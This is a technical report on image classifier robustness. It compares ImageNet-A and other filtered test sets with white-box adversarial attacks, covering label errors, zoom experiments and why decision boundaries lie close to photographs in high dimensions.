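In 986 of the photographs, the object's longer side spans less than an eighth of the frame, or under 28 pixels in a standard 224-pixel input. Doubling the size greatly improves accuracy on these objects, which is a plausible reason networks with high-resolution inputs do well on ImageNet-A.

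In the 2,140 photographs in the first row, the object already takes up more than half of the frame in at least one direction. Cropping them removes little, and ResNet-50 still gets only 11.9% right. Their difficulty must lie mostly in the object itself, for example an unusual pose, an obstruction or strange lighting.

A human test on a related dataset supports this. Li and colleagues removed photographs with very small objects and crops that ResNet-50 could recognise, then trimmed the rest so that the object filled about as much of the frame as it does in ImageNet. Two people classified 600 of the resulting 3,286 images and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. EfficientNet-B7 scored 36.3% on the full set, and 49.6% when trained with AdvProp. Networks of that generation were therefore far behind people even when the object was easy to find.

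Human accuracy estimates depend on who takes the test. The researchers began with four people but excluded two who scored below 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The 90% estimate for ImageNet-A comes from the students who worked on the dataset and had memorized its classes. Someone without that preparation would probably score lower.

### What zooming in achieves

Taesiri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with zoom experiments that used no detectors or hand-drawn boxes. They resized each photograph to 36 scales, from 10 to 1,024 pixels on the shorter side, and cropped a 224 × 224 patch at nine positions in each, giving 324 versions. They counted a photograph as correct if the network got at least one version right. They also picked out the 36 versions that mattered most.

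| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 versions | Best of 324 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6 | 68.4 | 78.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 18.0 | 100.0 |

The 66.7% in the last column is no evidence of skill, because with 324 attempts at 200 labels, someone who tried every label in turn would always hit the right one. The middle column is more meaningful because all four networks score well above the 18% that 36 different guesses would achieve. It is still an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the 36 versions, and nobody knows in advance which version of a photograph a network will get right.

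A simpler experiment avoids both problems by enlarging every photograph and taking the central patch, which gives the network one attempt per image with no knowledge of the answer. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% and ViT-B/32's to 24.69%. ResNet-50 gained more from this than from ImageNet-21K pretraining, with no change to its parameters. Some of its gain may come from the new framing, since the researchers had selected images that ResNet-50 got wrong as originally framed. But ViT-B/32, which had no role in the filtering, also gained 15 points.

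The central patch works because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small but near the middle. For each of the nine positions, Taesiri and colleagues measured how often ResNet-50 gave the right answer at one or more scales. The centre scored about 25 points higher than the worst position on ImageNet-A, but only one to five points higher on ImageNet and on two sets of drawings and other renditions. Small size is therefore a bigger obstacle than off-centre placement. They warn that models may improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom to the centre, although the test is meant to measure recognition of objects in unusual forms.

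Zooming to the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks but not CLIP's, which seems to need some background around the object. CLIP also scores 71.3% with the standard crop, more than ResNet-50 scores with the best of 324 crops. Zooming alone can't account for that difference, and Taesiri and colleagues attribute it to CLIP's internet-scale training data, which would have included a much wider range of poses, styles and shapes.

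### Filtering against CLIP instead

The same team built a new test set, ImageNet-Hard, from several existing sets, including ImageNet-A. They chose photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 versions of each photograph. After cleaning the labels, they had 10,980 images. CLIP scores 1.9% on them, and CLIP with a larger, 336-pixel input scores 2.0%. ResNet-50 scores 14.7% and ViT-B/32 18.5%.

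This reverses the ranking on ImageNet-A, where CLIP is 71 points ahead of ResNet-50. It is the clearest evidence that a filtered set lowers the scores of the network used to filter it and of that network's close relatives. All 68 models tested from OpenCLIP, a family built on the same approach as CLIP, also scored below 16%. EfficientNet-L2, with its 800-pixel input, scored highest, at 39.0%. It also scores higher than CLIP on ImageNet-A and was not used to build either set, so its lead can't come from the choice of filter.

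### Wrong labels

Keeping only the images that ResNet-50 got wrong also raises the share of mislabeled images. Suppose that 1% of the 81,413 images downloaded for the dragonfly class, or 814 images, showed something else. A good classifier would almost never label these as dragonflies, so nearly all of them would pass the ResNet-50 filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 images that remained. The manual selection at the end is therefore important for removing them.

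The selection seems to have removed most mislabelled photographs. While cropping all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, volunteers recruited by Li and colleagues excluded 127 (1.7%) that showed objects from several classes or that they couldn't recognise even with the label in front of them. One photograph labelled as an ambulance contains no ambulance, and one labelled as a cucumber shows eyeshades that look like cucumber slices. Others show the named object alongside a second one, such as a pug next to a basketball. The plainly wrong labels they caught therefore make up less than 1.7% of the dataset, although the volunteers may have overlooked some while drawing boxes.

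CLIP gave the official label for 97.2% of the photographs in at least one of 36 versions, which would be unlikely if many of the labels were wrong. A higher label error rate that is sometimes quoted, 14.7%, is Taesiri and colleagues' estimate for ImageNet-Hard. They collected those images from several datasets because CLIP failed on them, so the figure doesn't apply to ImageNet-A.

A network with 83.7% accuracy misclassifies about 1,220 of the 7,500 photographs. Even if it got all 127 doubtful ones wrong, they would make up only about a tenth of its mistakes.

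## Fixed test images and images recomputed for each model

ImageNet-A has contained the same 7,500 photographs since Hendrycks and colleagues published it, and they chose photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. A white-box attack instead searches for new perturbations against each classifier tested. This may explain why accuracy has risen so much on ImageNet-A and so little under attack. A fixed test gets easier as new models stop sharing the old model's weaknesses, while an attack targets the current model's weaknesses each time. On this account, it makes no difference that one test uses photographs and the other uses altered pixels.

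Comparing ImageNet-A with PGD can't settle the matter, because the two differ in both respects.

| | Same images for every model | New search for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and natural-looking images | ImageNet-A | Hard images filtered against the current model |
| Changes of a few gray levels | Perturbations computed on another model | PGD, AutoAttack |

If the explanation is right, accuracy on perturbations computed for another model should be high and rise with scale. Accuracy on hard images selected because recent models misclassify them should fall back towards zero.

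### Two correlations from different sets of models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suggested much the same explanation. They asked which AI safety benchmarks merely track a model's general ability, and for image classifiers they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of ability. Their statistic was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of $n$ models on two tests:

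$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 97.9% for ImageNet-A and −41.8% for accuracy under PGD at 8/255. For the 63 models in the ImageNet-A comparison, a correlation of 97.9% means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about four places. Ren and colleagues concluded that static benchmarks may be more likely than dynamic attacks to measure general ability.

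The two correlations come from different sets of models, however. The appendix lists 63 standard-trained classifiers for ImageNet-A, from small mobile networks to large ConvNeXt and DINOv2 models. For PGD it lists 64 models, all adversarially trained except one ordinary ResNet-50. Of the 63 adversarially trained models, 51 are versions of four ResNet designs, with each design trained against perturbations of many different sizes. The smallest perturbation size is an L2 norm of 0.01. Spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, that is less than a hundredth of a gray level per value, so the models trained at that size are effectively standard-trained.

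Adversarial training against larger perturbations usually lowers ordinary accuracy and raises accuracy under attack. Models that differ mainly in the perturbation size used in training will therefore tend to show a negative correlation between the two, whatever the effect of model size. The −41.8% figure is almost no evidence about how making standard-trained classifiers larger affects their robustness. The 63 standard-trained models wouldn't have given a useful figure either, since nearly all would score about zero at 8/255 and their ranking would be mostly noise.

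The language-model half of the study makes a cleaner comparison because it uses the same 26 chat models throughout. Accuracy on ANLI, a fixed set of sentence pairs written to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model produce content it should refuse, had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%. But all three jailbreak sets were transfer attacks, which were not recomputed for each model. Models therefore don't always do better on a fixed test as they improve, and whether a test is fixed or recomputed can't be the whole explanation.

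### Perturbations held fixed

A perturbation computed on another model is only one of the changes that the budget allows, so accuracy on it can never be lower than true robust accuracy. In practice it is much higher. In tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, perturbations computed on a transformer lowered a ResNet's accuracy by 2.5 points, while perturbations computed on the ResNet itself lowered it by 74. In Orhan's tests, accuracy on perturbations computed on a small ResNeXt-50 rose with extra training images and with width.

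Part of that rise is better ordinary accuracy. The drop from each model's accuracy on unaltered photographs to its accuracy on perturbed ones shrank from 9.4 points to 2.8. Most of this improvement came with the extra training images. Among the four Instagram models, which differ only in width, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 2.8. The ImageNet-only model was also the most similar to the ResNeXt-50, with a similar design and the same training photographs, so it probably shared more of its weaknesses. ImageNet-A similarly disadvantages models related to ResNet-50.

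These results support the explanation. The altered pixels are just as artificial as in a white-box attack, yet accuracy is high and rises with scale when the perturbations are fixed rather than recomputed for each model. Perturbations designed to transfer between models would probably reduce accuracy more than these did.

### Thirty-six models under fixed alterations

Zimmerli and colleagues studied fixed alterations on a much larger scale. Their 36 models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They include ordinary supervised classifiers, models trained without labels and models trained on captions. The study used six types of attack:

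- Random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
- Semi-transparent patterns of circles, diamonds, squares or knitted lines laid over the photograph, inspired by online captchas.
- A more adjustable family of overlays made of nested polygons.
- Objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds.
- The blur, noise, weather and other corruptions of ImageNet-C.
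- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

All six are black-box attacks, which means that they use nothing about the model's design, parameters or gradients.

The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the effect of training images disappeared when the fit included both variables. The average success rate was close to 50% against ResNet-50 and 10.3% against the largest DINOv2 model. Differences between the three kinds of training were small compared with the spread within each.

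Comparing models of the same design shows the effect of extra data more clearly. A CLIP model with 427.6 million parameters had an average attack success rate of 27.1% after training on 400 million images, and 24.3% after training on 2.5 billion gathered by the same method. Two other models of this size, trained on 2 billion images selected differently, had rates of 24.0% and 18.5%. The choice of images therefore mattered at least as much as a sixfold increase in their number. For BEiTv2, a base-size transformer, additional training on ImageNet-21K lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%.

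None of the six attacks was gradient-based or limited to a small norm, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Their paper has "adversarial robustness" in its title, but its results don't conflict with the near-zero accuracy of standard-trained models under white-box attack. The study falls in the left-hand column of the table above, where scale should help if the explanation is right.

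The results for the best of those CLIP models do give some support to the right-hand column. The 18.5% for that model is an average over 24 variants of the attacks. The most damaging variant, a pattern of circles at high opacity, succeeded on 69.8% of the photographs the model had classified correctly. Choosing the worst of 24 ready-made alterations is a very weak form of adaptation, yet it more than tripled the success rate.

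Fixed alterations are also easy to train against. Six people kept over 93% accuracy on photographs from ten classes when polygon masks were laid over the images. At the highest opacity, ResNet-50 scored 26.2% and the base-size DINOv2 scored 86.5%. Another ResNet-50, fine-tuned for three epochs on a mix of masked and unmasked photographs, scored 87.2%. Zimmerli and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks followed a fixed recipe, so under this report's definition it is ordinary augmentation. It brought the smaller ResNet-50 level with DINOv2, but the benefit didn't carry over to masks in new colours.

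### Hard images filtered against newer models

The opposite experiment keeps the images natural or natural-looking and replaces the outdated filter. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with images generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The images, such as a backpack in a wheat field, showed objects from 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94% or more of them correctly, so the odd combinations alone were not difficult.

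They then kept only the images that four models all got wrong: an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14. Online workers checked that each image showed the intended object. The final set has 4,835 images. The table gives the accuracy of other models, in percent. The last column is for ImageNet photographs that Zhang and colleagues filtered with the same four models.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Filtered ImageNet photographs |
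|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 62.8 | 10.3 | not tested |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 12.0 | not tested |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 9.3 | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 | 41.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

Accuracy fell by up to 60 points, and the larger ViT did no better than the smaller one. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which combine an image model with a language model, seem to hold up better, but they had the easier task of choosing between two names, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. LLaVA did no better than guessing, which would score 50%.

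A newer filter thus undoes much of the progress, as the explanation predicts. But the new set is also fixed, and it has started to get easier in the same way as ImageNet-A. Across 25 models, accuracy on ImageNet-D rises with ImageNet accuracy, and pretraining on more data helped ConvNeXt on all three kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small ResNet-18 on generated images that the filter models had classified correctly. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%, compared with 10.4% when the extra training images came from ImageNet.

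ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues filtered against CLIP, allows a clearer comparison of model sizes within one family. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 scores 15.6% on it, and the far larger ViT-bigG/14 scores 15.9%. EfficientNets grow in input resolution as well as parameters, and their accuracy rises from 16.6% for the smallest to 23.2% for B7 and 39.0% for L2. Scale therefore helps on this refreshed set too, but mainly for models unrelated to the filter.

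Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects cut from photographs onto eight kinds of background and used 20 classifiers to find the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, such as trucks on the sea and airplanes in front of buildings. Another 20 classifiers, kept strictly separate, were available for testing. Among the 14 of these whose accuracy barely changed from pasting alone, mean accuracy on new photographs was 50.3% with random assignments and 43.7% with the hardest one. No classifier that reliably outperformed another across all the backgrounds reliably lost that lead on the hardest assignment.

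Li fixed the assignment once because a new search for each classifier would give each one a different test set, making their scores incomparable. White-box accuracy avoids this problem by using the same photographs and budget for every model and scoring each model on the worst permitted version of each photograph. But the comparison is fair only if the attack comes equally close to the worst case for every model.

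Li's result and ImageNet-D also show that natural failures transfer between models more than artificial ones do. Images that a few classifiers get wrong are hard for most other classifiers of the same period, so a fixed set of them stays difficult for a while. Perturbations of one gray level computed on one model have almost no effect on a model of a different design. Natural difficulty is partly a property of the image, whereas the effect of a small perturbation seems to depend mostly on the particular network.

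### Wrong labels in refreshed sets

Filtering also collects mislabelled photographs, which makes the fall in accuracy look larger than it is. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which two teams have relabelled by hand. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the full set, $f$ the share of photographs that survive the filter, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled photographs that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

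$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

All 66 classifiers in the main group misclassified 1,892 of the 50,000 photographs, so $f$ = 3.8%. Of those whose relabelling was conclusive, 61% had a wrong label. Solving for $c$ shows that about a fifth of all wrongly labelled photographs were among these 1,892, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. The table shows the results of applying several filters to the same photographs.

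| Filter | Photographs that survive | Survivors with a wrong label | Correctly labelled survivors, as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% | 18% |
| The four models behind ImageNet-D | 10.8% | 41.4% | 6.3% |
| 66 supervised classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | 1.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, all 324 crops | 3.3% | 53.6% | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues selected their ImageNet photographs with the same kind of filter as in the second row, so roughly two in five probably carried the wrong label. CLIP ViT-B/16's 11.1% on them therefore partly reflects bad labels. The generated images are a fairer test because people checked them after the filter.

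ImageNet-Hard also has more label errors than Taesiri and colleagues estimated when they created it. They put the noise in the whole set at 14.7%, but 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Bad labels alone don't explain the low scores, because the best model's accuracy changed by only about one point when Guo scored models against the objects actually present in these images.

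ImageNet-A has more reliable labels because its creators used only 200 clearly different classes and picked the final photographs by hand. One annotator labelled a sample without seeing the official labels, and the disagreements suggest an error rate of 10%, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%. That is no higher than in ImageNet itself, but well above the 1.7% that volunteers had excluded while drawing boxes. If the 10% estimate is right, EfficientNet-L2's 2019 score of 83.7% was already close to the highest possible with these labels.

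### Natural failures become rare, perturbations do not

Any classifier scores zero on a set filtered to keep only the photographs it gets wrong, so improvement shows up only in the share of photographs that survive the filter. About 18% of ImageNet's validation photographs are correctly labelled but misclassified by one ResNet-50, while 1.5% survive filtering against 66 classifiers. Many of that 1.5% show several objects, any of which a classifier might reasonably name. Guo counted only 204 correctly labelled photographs, 0.4% of the total, that show a single object and that all 66 classifiers got wrong. At that rate, building a set the size of ImageNet-A would require searching about 1.8 million photographs.

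An earlier manual review is consistent with this. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined every mistake that a few top ImageNet models still made and found that nearly half were not actually mistakes. The reviewers judged about 40% to be obviously wrong, and the worst of these became a new test set of just 68 photographs.

Finding failures with small perturbations requires no such search through photographs. With perturbations of four gray levels, white-box attacks on standard-trained classifiers find a change that causes an error for nearly every image, including the easy ones that every model gets right. Collecting 7,500 such failures therefore takes little more than 7,500 photographs, and the number hardly changes for larger classifiers.

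Image generators can be used to search for natural-looking failures separately for each model. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a classifier's gradients to steer Stable Diffusion towards images that the classifier gets wrong, then tests those images on other classifiers. Like PGD, this search adapts to the classifier, but it can change the whole image. Its successes show that the classifier fails on some natural-looking images, but they do not show that any given photograph has a failure within a few gray levels of it.

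The distinction between fixed and recomputed test images therefore explains part of the contrast, including the rapid rise of ImageNet-A scores, their sharp drop when researchers update the filter, and the high accuracy of large models on perturbations borrowed from other networks. It doesn't explain why a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on natural photographs still misclassifies almost all of them after small worst-case perturbations.

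## Why a lower error rate moves the decision boundary so little

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which its answer switches from one label to another. Ordinary accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each photograph lies, whereas robust accuracy also depends on the photograph's distance from the boundary. Better classifiers put more photographs on the right side. But a colour image has so many pixel values that the boundary can lie within a gray level of nearly every photograph while the classifier still makes very few mistakes on ordinary or randomly altered images.

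### Many small changes in the same direction

Let $g(x)$ be the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest wrong score, and let $w$ be its gradient with respect to the $n$ pixel values. Close to a photograph $x$, the margin after a change $\delta$ is roughly $g(x) + \sum_j w_j\delta_j$. An attacker who may change each value by up to ε does the most damage by moving every value against the sign of its gradient entry. The margin then falls by

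$$\varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. This is the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blame the vulnerability of neural networks on their being too close to linear.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, scaled here from 0 to 1. If every entry of the margin's gradient is +0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by one gray level in the worst direction shifts the margin by (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. If each direction is instead chosen at random with equal odds, most of the changes cancel out, and the shift has a standard deviation of (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The worst-case shift is 388 times that standard deviation, and 388 is the square root of the number of pixel values. For random changes to typically shift the margin by 5.9, each would have to be 388 gray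 levels, more than the full range of 255.

Training on random noise is therefore a poor way to prevent worst-case failures. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range. After ordinary training, their network had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. Adding random noise of up to the same size during training gave 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although a stronger attack would probably have raised that figure.

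A shift of 5.9 matters only in comparison with the margin. The smallest budget that reaches a flat boundary is

$$d_\infty = \frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_1}$$

With a margin of 10 and the gradient above, the distance to the decision boundary is 1.7 gray levels. For the same margin to give a distance of four gray levels, the average gradient entry would have to be below 0.0042. Scaling up all the scores doesn't increase the distance, because the margin and the gradient grow by the same factor.

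High dimension makes a large L1 norm easy to get but doesn't require one. Suppose we replace each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies and divide every weight of a linear classifier by four. The image has four times as many values, but the scores, the L1 norm and the distance to the boundary in gray levels stay the same. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that a network with enough hidden units can in principle stay constant around each training image and still separate the classes, which a linear classifier cannot do. Their argument explains why vulnerable classifiers are easy to produce, but doesn't settle whether robust ones are possible.

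### From errors in noise to the distance of the boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the distance of the boundary to the classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise, which is easier to measure. They made noisy copies of a photograph by adding to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the share of these copies that the classifier gets wrong.

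If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixel values there are. The noise crosses a boundary at L2 distance $d$ with probability $\mu = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

The decision boundary is 2.33σ away at an error rate of 1%, 3.09σ away at 0.1%, and 4.75σ away at one in a million. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only about doubles the distance, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ at distance $d$. The distance therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the error rate.

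The table applies the formula to a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.1, which is strong noise of about 25 gray levels. The last column spreads the distance evenly over all 150,528 values, which gives the smallest per-value limit that could reach the boundary. An attacker would need a limit about 25% larger if the gradient entries followed a normal distribution.

| Error rate in noise | Distance in multiples of σ | L2 distance | Change per value, in gray levels |
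|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| About 10⁻⁵² | 15.2 | 1.52 | 1.0 |
| About 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ | 60.9 | 6.09 | 4.0 |

A flat boundary can be at least one gray level away only if the classifier misclassifies no more than about one in 10⁵² noisy copies of the image. For four gray levels, the error rate would need some 800 zeros after the decimal point. Real networks make far more errors. Ford and colleagues report that an ordinary Inception v3 correctly classified 40.3% of ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, averaged over five noise levels, and 67.5% after training with such noise. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

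A typical noisy copy is at an L2 distance of about σ√n from the photograph, which is 38.8 here. That is 167 times the distance to the boundary of a classifier with a 1% error rate, which is 0.23.

The μ in the formula is the error rate among noisy copies of one photograph. The formula doesn't include the share of validation or ImageNet-A photographs that a model gets wrong. A model that recognises more ImageNet-A photographs has more of them on the correct side of the boundary, but this alone doesn't imply anything about how far they are from it.

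To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images the distance was close to 2.33σ, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whether or not the network was trained with noise. They conclude that harmful perturbations are about as close as one would expect from the networks' performance in noise, so strangely shaped boundaries aren't needed to explain them.

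The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how robust any classifier can be on the noisy copies. If a classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to it, so they could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer mistakes on them.

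### Where the boundary isn't flat

The theorem doesn't cover the original photograph. With σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies are about 38.8 away from it, so a classifier could misclassify 1% of them and still correctly classify every image within a distance of 30. Errors in noise therefore rule out a large safe region around the photograph only if the boundary is roughly flat.

Adversarial training produces boundaries farther away than the flat model predicts. Ford and colleagues found the largest deviation in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. A network that the same team adversarially trained on handwritten digits resisted small perturbations much better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise. Human vision may be another case. The standard budgets are based on the assumption that people keep giving the same label after a change of four gray levels.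 If people had flat boundaries, they could do this only with the implausibly small error rate in the last row of the table.

The formula can also overestimate the distance to the boundary. In one example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a boundary at 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which an attack aimed at that label succeeded. But an attack that accepted any wrong label produced "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance and in a direction that random changes seldom take.

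More training data improves the decision boundary mainly where there is data. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses an artificial visual task in which the true boundary between the classes is known and training on unlimited data can be approximated. The remaining test errors lay close to the true boundary, on images that people would also find difficult, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only perturbations that led to another image the task could produce reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Almost all the vulnerability in this task lay in directions in which its images do not vary, so extra examples did little to correct it.

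*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a geometric version of the same idea. It finds that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has a dimension orders of magnitude higher than the set of natural images people would assign to that class. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the space around it tends to be close to any given point in that space. For example, in $n$ dimensions, the distance from a random point to a flat $k$-dimensional subspace through the origin is about $\sqrt{1-k/n}$ times the length of the point, or a tenth of that length if the subspace has 99% of the dimensions. A network's region for "toaster" could therefore pass close to every photograph of a dog even if the network never mistakes a real dog for a toaster.

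### Larger images

Bigger models often take higher-resolution input, which gives the attacker more values to change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace the effect to how engineers set a network's parameters before training begins. The usual recipe gives the weights into a neuron a variance inversely proportional to the number of its inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. If a neuron reads all $n$ pixel values, a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the sum of the $n$ absolute weights grows as

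$$n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

They prove that the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows in the same way for a wide class of deep networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of the number and arrangement of layers. The proof assumes ReLU activation functions, independent random weights and no shortcut connections, and it holds only before training. Increasing the image size from 224 to 384 pixels on a side would multiply the worst-case shift by 1.7, and increasing it from 224 to the 800 pixels of EfficientNet-L2 would multiply it by 3.6.

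To check whether this still holds after training, the team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Ordinary accuracy didn't depend on the size, but the gradient norm still grew with √n, and so did vulnerability to PGD at about a fifth of a gray level. Adversarial training weakened the dependence and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Continuing to train a network after its training loss had stopped falling raised test accuracy slightly but made the gradients on the test images much larger.

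Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that input size causes the vulnerability. The networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each batch of images. Galloway and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits and trained small networks with and without this layer. They also tried weight decay, which penalises large parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy under an iterated attack with a budget of a tenth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, or about 3% of the pixel range.

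| Side of the image | Neither | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7 | 22.9 | not reported | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2 | 8.6 | 87.9 | 66.2 |
| 84 | 47.6 | 6.1 | 87.9 | 65.1 |

With weight decay alone, accuracy under attack was the same at both sizes, and Galloway and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent link between input size and vulnerability. Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack at every size, but it can't be the whole cause of the drop with size, because accuracy also fell with size in networks that had neither batch normalisation nor weight decay. In four pairs of VGG networks on ImageNet that differed only in batch normalisation, the layer raised clean top-5 accuracy by about one point but lowered top-5 accuracy under a PGD attack of roughly half a gray level by 8.5 to 11 points.

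Digits enlarged by copying pixels contain no new detail, so a network can cancel the effect by averaging each block. Real photographs are a harder test. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side. At each size, they trained four kinds of network, with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change that made a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

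As the image side grew from 64 to 400 pixels, this change shrank for the most robust model at each size by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the AI-generated images. On the food photographs, the typical change per value fell from 0.94 to 0.33 gray levels for a standard-trained ResNet-50 and from 4.5 to 1.9 for an adversarially trained one. The total L2 length of the change more than doubled for the standard-trained network, from 0.41 to 0.91, but it was spread over 39 times as many values.

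One of the four networks was a frozen CLIP model that resizes every image to 224 pixels before processing it. Its input size stayed the same, but the perturbation needed to fool it still shrank by a factor of 6.5 on the food photographs. Part of the effect therefore comes from larger images giving the attacker more possible patterns. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine how much is due to geometry and how much to network design.

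Higher resolution improves accuracy on ImageNet-A by making small objects easier to recognise, but it reduces worst-case robustness by giving an attacker more values to change. This reduction is far too small to explain near-zero accuracy under changes of four gray levels, since standard-trained networks also fail at 32 pixels. An attacker also had to change each value more to cause an error in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 pixels than in the standard-trained one at 64.

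### Theorems about every classifier

Some theorists have tried to prove that no classifier could do much better. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats an image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. In high dimensions, if a set fills at least half the cube, almost every point in the cube is in the set or close to it. So if a classifier assigns at most half the cube to class $c$, almost every image in the cube either has another label or is close to an image that does.

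To get from all images to the images of class $c$, the theorem needs a limit on how tightly that class is packed. Let $U_c$ be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the cube. An image drawn from the class is then either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a wrong label with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

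This version is from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, with a misprint in the theorem corrected. With $U_c = 1$ and ε = 2, the probability is above 99.9999%. A distance of 2, spread evenly over a 224×224 color image, changes each channel value by only about 1.3 gray levels.

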